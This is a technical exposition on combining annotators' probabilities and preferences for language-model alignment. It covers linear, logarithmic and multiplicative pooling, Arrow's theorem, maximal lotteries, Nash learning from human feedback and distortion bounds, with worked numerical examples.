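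Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, calculate how much unknown correlations can worsen a combined forecast. Two experts forecast a yes-or-no event, and someone who knows neither the prior nor the experts' evidence must combine their forecasts. The combined forecast's excess error is its expected squared error minus that of an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence and knows how it arose. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a rule that adds weighted log-odds keeps the excess error below 0.0226 in the worst case. If the evidence may be correlated in any way, no rule can guarantee an excess error below 0.25, and always answering 50% guarantees at most 0.25.

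Correlation can hide information as well as exaggerate it. Suppose two experts each see a different one of two fair coin tosses, and each must estimate the probability that the tosses match. Each can only say 50%, although together they have enough information to know the answer.

A rough remedy is to decide how many independent witnesses the annotators are worth. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each should get an exponent of 3/5. In another example, two people each give a claim a probability of 0.6, then talk and both move to 0.69. A third person, at 0.8, then hears from both. Multiplying all three probabilities gives 0.95. Giving the two who talked an exponent of 1/2 each reduces this to 0.90, which is the right answer for the three original opinions.

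In a simple case one can calculate the number. Treat each annotator's evidence as a measurement with a Gaussian error of variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The average of n such measurements has an error variance of σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent ones has a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

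Under this model, the correct posterior multiplies each annotator's log-likelihood by m/n. The pool is π0·exp((m/n)·Σ ri/β), which is equivalent to averaging the rewards and replacing β with β/m. If ρ = 0, this is the multiplicative pool, and if ρ = 1, it is the equal-weight logarithmic pool. For annotators 1 and 2, ρ = 0.5 gives m = 4/3 and a pool of (0.194, 0.612, 0.194).

The correction has a large effect on big groups. With 100 annotators and a correlation of only 0.1, m is 9.2, and the group's probability that the response is accurate falls from near-certainty to 86%. Adding more annotators hardly helps, because m always stays below 10 at that correlation.

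ρ should measure the correlation between annotators' errors. How often they agree is a poor guide to it, because good annotators agree when they are right. A developer can estimate ρ from questions with known answers, but the estimate may be of little use for disputed cases, and ρ is undefined for questions with no right answer.

False confidence can also come from multiplying probabilities for the wrong thing. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin that is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time. Two people with independent evidence about the type of coin each give heads a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these and normalizing gives 0.69, which is higher than either type of coin allows. Because their evidence is about the type of coin, they should multiply their probabilities for each type and then calculate the chance of heads. This gives a probability only slightly above 0.6.

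Annotators' evidence may also concern how good each response is, rather than which single response is correct. Suppose 100 annotators independently conclude that one response's reward is 1 higher than another's. Multiplying their likelihoods for the size of this gap makes the developer more certain that it is 1. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the model should then give the better response 73% of the time, as it would for one annotator. Multiplying the annotators' policies instead increases the gap to 100, so the model practically never gives the other response.

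## Voting rules: using only who prefers which response

Linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pooling all depend on the sizes of the annotators' rewards. If annotator 1's rewards double, each rule produces a different model, even though annotator 1 still ranks A above B and B above C. Critics object that the sizes have no common unit. If one person's reward gap is 2 and another's is 1, the first person does not necessarily care twice as much, so averaging or adding their rewards combines quantities that nobody knows how to compare. Kenneth Arrow, whose work in the 1950s began modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces his view to neoclassical economists such as Vilfredo Pareto and Lionel Robbins.

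Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer rescales each annotator's rewards to run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. Annotator 1 then scores A at 1, B at 0.74 and C at 0. If someone adds a fourth response that annotator 1 finds terrible, with a reward of −10, B's score rises to 0.91. The gap between A and B shrinks from 0.26 to 0.09, although annotator 1's opinion of each hasn't changed.

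The critics therefore propose to use only who prefers which response, as in a vote.

### Arrow's conditions

Suppose each annotator ranks the responses, and the developer wants a complete and consistent ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto:* if everyone prefers y to y', so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's preference between y and y' depends only on how individuals rank those two.
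- *Non-dictatorship:* no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual lesson that independence has to be weakened. That leaves many rules, and they can disagree completely. In their example, 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z:

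| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, picks Z. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks X. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority, picks Y.

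### Maximal lotteries

A language model samples its responses, so it doesn't need a single winner. Let P(y ≻ y') be the mean preference rate, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y', and define the margin between two responses as

M(y, y') = P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y).

A distribution p over responses is a maximal lottery if, for every distribution q, a response drawn from p has an expected margin of at least zero over one drawn from q. This means that no other distribution beats p on average when annotators vote between a random response from each.

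Such a distribution always exists. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a distribution, and the first player's score is the expected margin of their distribution over the second player's. Let v be the highest score the first player can guarantee. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that v is also the lowest limit the second player can enforce on that score. But both players have the same options, and swapping them only reverses the sign of the margin, so this limit must also equal −v. Therefore v is zero. Any distribution that guarantees the first player a score of at least zero is a maximal lottery, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

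For the 23 people, the maximal lottery picks X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z with 1/11. Its expected margin against X is zero, because Y loses to X by one vote, Z beats X by seven, and the lottery picks Y seven times as often as Z. Its expected margins against Y and Z are also zero.

A response that beats every other by a majority is called a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always selects it. In the running example, B beats both A and C with a mean preference rate of 61%, so the lottery gives B a probability of 1. This result depends on how often each annotator prefers B. If annotators 1 and 2 instead cast one vote per pair for the response they prefer, every contest is a tie, and any distribution over A, B and C is a maximal lottery.

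Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that two axioms single out maximal lotteries. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of one option leave the other options' probabilities unchanged, and that the variants divide their combined probability in the same proportions as in a separate vote among themselves. No deterministic rule satisfies both axioms. The 2015 theorem describes a population by the fraction of people with each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026).

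Arrow's own conditions also lead to maximal lotteries if the group may choose lotteries and its preferences need not be transitive. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove that only one rule then meets his conditions and treats everyone equally, and that it ranks the maximal lotteries highest. The theorem assumes that people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the response they like better. Annotator 1 would therefore have to prefer a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C to the certainty of B, because the gamble gives something better 60% of the time. But by annotator 1's rewards, the gamble is worth less than B (−1.42 versus −0.92).

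Brandl and Brandt find that if people instead compare lotteries by expected utility, equal treatment and Arrow's conditions are compatible only when everyone sorts the options into just two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The Arrovian argument for maximal lotteries therefore assumes that the size of a preference doesn't matter, so it cannot persuade someone who thinks size does matter.

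### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this kind of vote into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case chance of beating another policy:

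max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

In practice each player also pays a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model. There is then exactly one equilibrium, which Vojnović writes as

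π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(R(y; π)/β),

where R(y; π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This looks like the Bayesian formula for π⋆, except that the "reward" now depends on the policy itself. It also always lies between 0 and 1, so the same β holds the policy much closer to π0. In the running example, B's chance of winning is 0.11 higher than A's or C's against any opponent. With β = 1, B gets a probability of only 0.36, and with β = 0.1 it gets 0.60.

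To reach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train the model against a logarithmic pool of its current policy and the reference model. The model and the pool each generate a response, and the reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the model's response is better. For policies that can assign any probability to each response, they prove that the distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the number of steps. In a test on summarising text, a large language model judge preferred one version of the method to a standard RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that a fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches rely on different learned models.

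They also argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability of about one third, and small changes in the groups' sizes change it only slightly. Maximising a fitted reward gives one response all the probability, and the same small changes can change which response that is. But with only two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium shifts just as abruptly, since the model goes from never producing a response to always producing it when support for it rises from 49% to 51%.

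### One strong preference against two mild ones

The earlier example from Vojnović's network shows why rules that use reward sizes and rules that use comparisons can pick different winners. These are the agents' weights and their rewards for all three responses:

| | Weight | y0 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's reward | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agent 2's reward | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent 3's reward | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
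| Weighted average reward | | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

By average reward, y0 wins easily. For the comparison rule, the Bradley–Terry model turns each gap into a choice probability. Agents 2 and 3 prefer y1 to y0 with probability 0.73, and agent 1 prefers y0 to y1 with probability 0.998. The weighted probability that y1 beats y0 is therefore

0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.549.

Since y1 also beats y2, with probability 0.573, it is the Condorcet winner. Agent 1 could not prevent this by preferring y0 more strongly, because even complete certainty would move the average only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 towards y0, while the other two agents together move it 0.75 × 0.231 = 0.173 towards y1.

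The result depends on the weights. If the three agents' choice probabilities are averaged with equal weights, y0 beats y1 with probability 0.512 and becomes the Condorcet winner. If each agent instead casts one vote for its favourite in each pair, y1 beats y0 by two votes to one. "Using only comparisons" can therefore mean either of two different rules, averaging choice probabilities or counting votes.

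Averaging choice probabilities still partly reflects how strong each preference is. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4, so a reward gap of 1 moves the probability 0.23 away from one half, close to the 0.25 that a straight line would give. A gap of 6 moves it by 0.498, where a straight line would give 1.5. For weak preferences, the comparison rule therefore gives almost the same result as averaging rewards. The two differ when some annotators have strong preferences, because the comparison rule caps each person's contribution.

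### How much average utility a rule can lose

Even if strengths of preference are real and comparable between people, a developer may be unable to measure them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a developer could lose by using only who prefers which response. They define a rule's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule obtains, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the rule might obtain only half of the best achievable average utility.

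They assume that each user's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(s·(u(x) − u(y))). The number s measures how sharply users distinguish between responses and is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) The bounds below hold in the limit of unlimited comparisons, and many of them use the quantity

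D = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 when s is large.

| | Policy free to leave π0 | Policy must stay near π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one comparison per user | at least D | at least D |
| Nash learning | exactly D | exactly D |
| Standard preference training | at most D², and at least about s for large s | can grow exponentially with s |

If a user gets utility 1 from one response and 0 from another but chooses the worse one 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then always obtains at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. Standard training with no limit on how far the policy can move from π0 guarantees only 18%.

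The proof for Nash learning is short. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic function at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s be its average slope between 0 and s. Because the curve flattens, ℓ is smaller than L, and for utilities between 0 and 1

σ(s·(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ s·(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

We now average the inequality over users, drawing x from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore, L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average utility. Since L/ℓ = D, the Nash policy achieves at least 1/D of the highest average utility.

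No rule can do better with one comparison per user, because different populations can produce identical data. Suppose a small minority gets utility 1 from response a and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a tiny utility from every response except a. For the right minority size, every pair of responses splits the comparisons evenly. The data then don't distinguish a from the other responses, but with many responses its average utility is D times that of any other. If users make two or more comparisons each, a rule could in principle detect the minority from patterns in individual users' choices. The bound still applies to Nash learning, standard training and any other rule that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other.

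The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any reference model π0, any limit on the KL divergence and any method of choosing which pairs users compare, as long as every pair could be chosen. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the guarantee holds relative to policies at least as close to π0 as the learned policy.

Standard training does badly when users compare responses that the model hardly ever produces. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons involve a popular response c to which the reference model π0 gives almost no probability. Response a has a small value for the large majority. Response b is useless to almost everyone, but a tiny minority loves it. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so the fitted reward ranks b above a. The policy can't move far enough from π0 to produce c often, which leaves a and b, and training favors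 b. If the developer draws the two responses in each pair in a correlated way instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

These bounds are worst cases. Developers often draw the responses for comparison from the reference model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of standard training can be in that case. The bounds also concern average utility, which presupposes that different people's utilities can be measured on a common scale, so they support Nash learning only for someone who accepts such comparisons between people.

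### The case for using strength

Defenders of likelihoods reply that choice frequencies show how strongly people prefer a response, given a noise model such as Bradley–Terry. Gölz and colleagues agree that enough repeated comparisons from one person would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. A developer who knew everyone's utilities in this way could choose the best response and achieve a distortion of 1.

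The developer may not need many comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, two per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. If everyone answered the same question twice, for instance, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time, while members of two opposing camps hardly ever would. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

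Ignoring the strength of preferences can produce bad results. Suppose a joke mildly amuses 51% of annotators and deeply insults the other 49%. If everyone has one vote, the maximal lottery always selects the joke. Averaging choice probabilities gives the minority some protection. If the majority's reward gap is 1, the majority must include more than 68% of annotators to outvote a minority that always rejects the joke. But if the majority's gap is 3, 53% is enough, however much the joke hurts the rest. Averaging rewards would let that 47% minority prevail if its gap were above 3.4.

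According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued that rankings may be enough for a voting method, but a planner who wants to rank outcomes by how good they are for society may need measures of welfare that can be compared across people. A developer who hires annotators to find out what would serve millions of users is closer to Sen's planner than to the organiser of an election. However, Roberts (2006) argues that even when both levels and differences of utility are comparable, the feasible rules must still leave out a range of questions about distribution.

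The comparability objection also still holds in a narrower form, because consistent choices can come from careful reading as well as from strong preferences. More comparisons cannot separate the two, since Bradley–Terry choice probabilities depend only on the product of sharpness and utility gap. Treating choice frequencies as preference strengths therefore requires assuming that all annotators are equally sharp, and evidence for that must come from outside the choices.

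### Updating before and after the vote

Voting gives up external Bayesianity, the requirement that updating on shared evidence have the same effect before and after pooling. Maximal lotteries violate it even when the evidence only rules out an option. Suppose the developer of the model for the 23 people learns that Z is dangerous and forbids it. If the developer removes Z from the finished lottery, X has a probability of 30% and Y has 70%. If the developer instead removes Z from everyone's ranking and runs the vote again, X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, so the model always produces X. Y had most of the probability in the original lottery only because Z beat X by a large margin.

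Graded evidence can have an equally drastic effect. In the running example, the maximal lottery always produces B. Suppose everyone accepts evidence that cuts B's likelihood to a third. Updating the lottery after the vote changes nothing, because B is the only response with any probability. If the annotators update before the vote, their odds for A over B and for C over B triple. A and C each beat B 53% of the time, and the new lottery never produces B. The logarithmic pool gives B a probability of 0.28 whether the update comes before or after pooling.

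The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, but the order still matters. The table applies Nash learning with β = 1 to the fact-check that halves the likelihood of C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash policy before the evidence | 0.321 | 0.358 | 0.321 |
| Pool first, then update | 0.382 | 0.427 | 0.191 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.308 |

If the annotators update first, the fact-check lowers C's chance of beating A only from 50% to 48%. It reduces both annotators' rewards for C, but annotator 1 almost never chose C anyway, and annotator 2 still nearly always prefers it to A.

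The developer could instead apply the fact-check to the reference model and leave the annotators' preferences unchanged. In this example, that gives the same result as updating the finished policy, because B's advantage over A and C is the same against every opponent. When preferences form a cycle, the results generally differ, because a new reference model changes the policy and therefore the opponents against which Nash learning measures each response.

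A supporter of voting can answer that the second vote is the right one. Once Z is unavailable, a majority prefers X to Y, and it is hard to see why a forbidden option should help Y. On this view, the developer should rerun the vote whenever the options or the evidence change. If an option disappears, the existing preference model can still compare the others, so the developer has to retrain the policy but doesn't need new annotations. But if there is new evidence about the remaining responses, the annotators may have to compare them again.

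## Which axioms can be held together

Linear pooling satisfies eventwise independence but violates external Bayesianity, and logarithmic pooling does the opposite. Genest showed in *A conflict between two axioms for combining subjective distributions* (1984) that requiring two axioms of this kind together leaves a rule that ignores all but one of the opinions. Other axioms conflict as well. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the number of responses and the distributions the rule must handle, and some of these assumptions fail for preference data.

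### Eventwise independence and external Bayesianity

With more than two possible responses, the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity are dictatorships, which always copy the same person's distribution.

Eventwise independence and unanimity preservation already leave only linear pooling, so the proof only has to show that linear pooling can give different results depending on whether annotators' distributions are updated on shared evidence before or after they are pooled. Raiffa showed that updating a linear pool multiplies each annotator's weight by the probability they gave the evidence. If two annotators have positive weight, we can choose distributions under which they give the evidence different probabilities and still disagree after learning it, while everyone else agrees with the second. Pooling before updating then shifts weight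 between the two, but updating before pooling leaves the weights unchanged, so the results differ. This can happen unless one annotator has all the weight.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015), in *Groupthink*, express the problem as an equation. If everyone learns that an event E has occurred, a linear pool gives A the same probability in either order only if

Σ wi·Pi(A | E) × Σ wi·Pi(E) = Σ wi·Pi(A | E)·Pi(E).

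The product of two averages must equal the average of the products. This fails whenever people who find E more probable also tend to favour A more, or less, once they know E. Suppose the developer forbids C in the running example, so E is "not C". Annotators 1 and 2 give E probabilities of 0.98 and 0.30, and they give A probabilities of 0.714 and 0.067 once they know E. The product of the averages is then 0.25, while the average of the products is 0.36.

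The theorem is usually stated for pooling rules defined on every combination of distributions, including those with zero probabilities. It also holds if all probabilities must be positive, as annotators' posteriors are when rewards are finite and π0 is positive. Eventwise independence still implies that the pooled distribution is a weighted sum of the annotators' distributions, plus at most a constant for each response, and unanimity preservation removes the constants.

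Giving up unanimity preservation hardly helps. As Russell and colleagues point out, if everyone gives a response probability zero, then learning that it will not occur changes nobody's distribution. An externally Bayesian pool cannot change either, so it must already give that response probability zero. Together with eventwise independence, this forces linear pooling. The argument requires evidence that rules a response out. If all evidence is graded, a rule that always gives response A probability one, whatever the annotators think, is both eventwise independent and externally Bayesian, and unanimity preservation is needed to exclude it.

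Rounding further limits the choice of pooling rule. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) describes a theorem for three or more responses when both the annotators' reports and the pool must be in whole percentages. If each response's pooled probability depends only on the individual probabilities of that response, the pool either always matches one annotator's report or doesn't depend on the reports at all. Simple averaging is ruled out because the average of 70% and 71%, for example, is not a whole percentage. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the pool more finely than the reports.

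The conflict also affects pooling one step at a time. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, study experts who describe a situation through a series of conditional probabilities, much as a language model does token by token. We can apply the numbers in one of their examples to two features of a response:

| | Takes a side | Cites sources, if it takes a side | Cites sources, if it doesn't |
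|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 30% |

Suppose the developer averages the two models' probabilities at each step. If the first step is whether to take a side, 30% of responses both take a side and cite sources. If the first step is whether to cite sources, 33% do both. Averaging the whole distributions gives 36%. Pennock and Wellman prove that any formula applied separately at each step produces such inconsistencies unless it violates unanimity preservation or makes one expert a dictator. They rely on an earlier theorem by Norman Dalkey, whose work on the subject includes RAND's *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*. A language model generates text in a fixed order, so the two results never need to be reconciled, but the token-by-token pool still depends on which feature comes first in the text.

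### Why two responses are different

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two responses, because the proof that only linear pooling works needs a third. With two, the pooled probabilities add up to one as long as the formula f satisfies f(1 − x) = 1 − f(x). Many formulas do. One is logarithmic pooling, which for two responses becomes

p = Π pi^wi / (Π pi^wi + Π (1 − pi)^wi),

where pi is annotator i's probability for the first response. Nothing else about the annotators appears in the formula, so the rule is eventwise independent. It also preserves unanimity, is externally Bayesian and need not be a dictatorship.

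When A and B are the only responses, annotator 1 gives A a probability of 5/7 and annotator 2 gives it 1/15, so equal-weight logarithmic pooling gives 0.297. Evidence that doubles A's odds raises this to 0.458, whether it arrives before or after pooling. Linear pooling starts at 0.390 and reaches 0.562 if the developer pools first, but 0.479 if the annotators update first. Having only two responses therefore allows a better rule, but linear pooling still depends on the order of pooling and updating.

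This exception matters because annotators usually compare responses two at a time. A developer could pool their preferences on each pair logarithmically. If every annotator fits the Bradley–Terry model, then for the group, as for each annotator, the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. The pooled preferences therefore match a single reward function, which is the average of the annotators' rewards. The group's preference between A and B then depends only on the individual preferences between A and B, however many other responses there are.

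This does not contradict Dietrich and List's theorem about pairwise choice probabilities, which allowed only weighted averages, because the theorem covers every set of pairwise probabilities that some distribution over rankings could produce, including sets that violate the Bradley–Terry model. Logarithmic pooling of pairs depends on that model and can give inconsistent probabilities when it fails. Suppose one person prefers x to y with probability 0.1% and is evenly split on the other two pairs. Another prefers y to z with probability 0.1% and is also evenly split on the rest. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3% for x over y, 3% for y over z and 50% for z over x. These probabilities add up to about 56%, but they should add up to at least 100% because every ranking makes at least one of the three statements true.

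### Agreement about a single response

Russell and colleagues illustrate a drawback of averaging with a company board that only wants to maximise expected profit. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3. The other half swaps these probabilities. Everyone considers the two outcomes independent. The board averages its members' probabilities whenever it decides on a bet.

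A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two factories succeeds. Every board member puts the chance of this at 5/9, so the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The broker now offers, for $18,000, a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. The broker has a matching offer ready in case the anvil factory succeeds.

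The board contradicted its earlier average. Under the pooled distribution from before the anvil factory failed, the balloon factory had a 5/9 probability of succeeding given that failure. At that probability, the second bet was worth only about $16,400.

Logarithmic pooling would have prevented the loss, because the board would have declined the first bet. The pooled distribution gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The board might dislike this result, since every member expected to profit from that bet. But it doesn't violate unanimity preservation, which applies only when people agree on the whole distribution.

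A further possible axiom is that if everyone gives an event the same probability, the pool does too. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy this axiom, respect conditioning on shared evidence, and treat all people alike and all outcomes alike. They assume at least two people, at least three outcomes, and a rule defined for every combination of distributions.

Annotators 1 and 2 show why. They agree on B and are mirror images on A and C, so these conditions force the pool to be (0.36, 0.28, 0.36). Now consider another pair of annotators, 3 and 4, who agree on A and are mirror images on B and C:

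| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 3 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.909 |
| Annotator 4 | 0.065 | 0.909 | 0.026 |
| Required pool | 0.065 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

If everyone learns that C is impossible, annotator 3's distribution becomes the same as annotator 1's, with odds of 5 to 2 for A over B, and annotator 4's becomes the same as annotator 2's, with odds of 1 to 14. Annotators 1 and 2 now have the same distributions as annotators 3 and 4, so the two pairs must have the same pool. But conditioning the first pair's pool gives A a probability of 0.56, and conditioning the second pair's pool gives it 0.12.

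A developer who wants the order of updating not to matter therefore cannot also guarantee that B will stay at 0.28 when both annotators assign it that value.

### Evidence that only one person has

Even the weaker unanimity axiom conflicts with individualwise Bayesianity, under which evidence has the same effect whether one person receives it before pooling or the group receives it afterwards. For positive distributions, only multiplicative rules satisfy individualwise Bayesianity. If n people all hold the distribution P, such a rule gives a pool proportional to P0·P^n, where P0 is fixed, and unanimity preservation requires this to be proportional to P. Applying this requirement to a uniform P shows that P0 must be uniform. The pool is then proportional to P^n for every P, which matches P only if P is uniform or n is 1. The conflict arises for any group of two or more people, even with only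 two responses.

Dietrich and List find unanimity preservation compelling when everyone has the same information, since people who agree have interpreted that information the same way. They reject it when the information is private, because separate evidence can reinforce a shared opinion, as it did for the two jurors who were each 75% sure.

External and individualwise Bayesianity also conflict. Suppose all n annotators learn the same fact-check, with likelihood L. If they update one at a time, individualwise Bayesianity requires multiplying the pool by L each time, for a total factor of L^n. External Bayesianity requires multiplying it by L only once. The two results agree for every L only if the pool always puts all its probability on one response.

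Evidence that only rules responses in or out is an exception, since likelihoods of 0 and 1 do not change when raised to the power n. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich uses this observation to distinguish six kinds of group Bayesianism. The kinds differ in who learns the evidence and in whether the evidence is always an event, meaning a set of outcomes to which the pool already assigns a probability.

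| | Everyone learns it | One person learns it | Any number may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is always an event | Geometric, at least one positive weight | Geometric, all weights positive | Geometric, all weights positive |
| Evidence may be graded | Geometric, weights sum to one | Multiplicative, every weight is one | No rule |

"Geometric" here means a rescaled product of the individual probabilities, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. The weights need not sum to one. Dietrich assumes more than two outcomes and at least one outcome to which everyone gives a positive probability. He also uses the two mild conditions on uniform opinions and continuity from the section on logarithmic pooling. The impossibility in the last cell needs neither of these two conditions. Linear pooling appears in the table only as a dictatorship, in cells that allow weights of zero.

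If any single annotator may learn that an event has occurred, the pooled distribution must then give that event probability 1. Every annotator therefore needs a positive weight, which gives each of them the veto discussed under logarithmic pooling.

For a language model, "the response is not C" is an event, but most evidence is graded. A fact-check, for example, makes some responses less suitable without excluding them. If a developer expects some fact-checks to reach every annotator and others to reach only one, their case therefore falls in the table cell with no rule.

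Dietrich suggests that this impossibility comes from keeping the list of outcomes too short. The developer could instead define each outcome as a response together with the fact-check's verdict. The verdict is then an event. Suppose the annotators share a prior over these pairs, made up of π0 and the likelihood of each verdict given each response. The developer multiplies the annotators' distributions over pairs and divides by n − 1 copies of the shared prior. If the verdict halves the likelihood of C, this gives (0.141, 0.789, 0.070) in the running example, whether annotator 1 alone learns the verdict, both annotators do, or the developer learns it after pooling. (The rule is absent from Dietrich's table because its shared prior can make the pool non-uniform when every annotator is uniform.)

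The remedy works for a fact-check the developer has planned. But it requires the developer to list the possible verdicts in advance and get everyone to agree on their likelihoods, which isn't feasible for everything annotators have learned over a lifetime.

Annotators may have no acceptable response in common, for example if one annotator's model produces only A and another's only C. Dietrich proves that a rule that must also cover such groups can at best be a dictatorship, or a version of one that raises the dictator's probabilities to a power. If one person may hold evidence privately, no rule remains. Finite rewards rule out such groups, because every posterior is then positive wherever π0 is.

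### Preserving independence

Another natural requirement is that if every annotator's model treats two features as independent, the pooled model should too. In 1984 Wagner proved that, except for dictatorships and other degenerate rules, eventwise independent rules cannot preserve independence in general. He and Genest extended the result in 1987 to all rules that obey the likelihood principle, including logarithmic pooling. According to Pennock and Wellman, the 1987 theorem applies only when there are at least five outcomes, whereas four are enough to rule out linear pooling.

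Logarithmic pooling can make independent features dependent once there are five possible outcomes. Suppose responses can be formal or informal, with or without sources. If these four kinds are the only outcomes, and the two features are independent in each annotator's model, they remain independent in the logarithmic pool. Now suppose both annotators' models produce each kind a quarter of the time, but formal responses with sources come in two wordings. Annotator 1's model gives the wordings probabilities of 0.24 and 0.01, and annotator 2's gives them 0.01 and 0.24. Because the models disagree about wording, the logarithmic pool produces formal responses with sources only 12% of the time. Each feature occurs 41% of the time in the pool, so they would occur together 17% of the time if they were independent.

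Pennock and Wellman find that logarithmic pooling does preserve a more useful kind of independence, between two features once all the others are known. Suppose the only features are a response's topic, its tone and whether it cites sources. If tone and citing sources are independent given the topic in every annotator's model, they are also independent given the topic in the pooled model. But two features that are independent in every annotator's model can still become dependent in the pooled model if both influence a third, such as length.

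Full independence preservation is too strong a requirement anyway. Russell and colleagues cite Wagner's example of a die. One person may think the die is fair, which makes "even" and "a multiple of three" independent. Another may think it is loaded in a way that happens to keep them independent. Nothing seems to be lost if pooling these opinions makes the two events slightly dependent. Dietrich and List would preserve only independence that reflects the causal structure of the situation.

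### Which axiom to give up

One response to all these conflicts is that a group need not be Bayesian. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, attribute this objection to the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek. A pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. Dietrich lends this some support by noting that an outside observer who treats everyone's opinions as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule violates all six of Dietrich's requirements. But he concludes that such an observer's beliefs are not the group's, and he considers the failure to update properly "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts the Bayesian paradigm.

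The objection seems stronger for annotators than for experts. The board's losses were clearly a mistake because its members shared a goal, and Russell and colleagues explicitly assume that the group has different opinions but the same values. Annotators 1 and 2, however, may want different things, and sampling responses from a policy doesn't involve accepting bets.

The argument from manipulation still holds because it doesn't depend on treating the group as an agent. Under linear pooling, whoever controls the timing of a fact-check can still influence the result. Dietrich and List point to Raiffa's examples of people who withhold information to gain this kind of advantage. The developer can prevent this manipulation by always updating the annotators' posteriors before pooling, but must then keep a separate model or reward function for each annotator and pool again whenever evidence arrives.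 With logarithmic pooling, the developer can discard the individual models and update only the pooled one.

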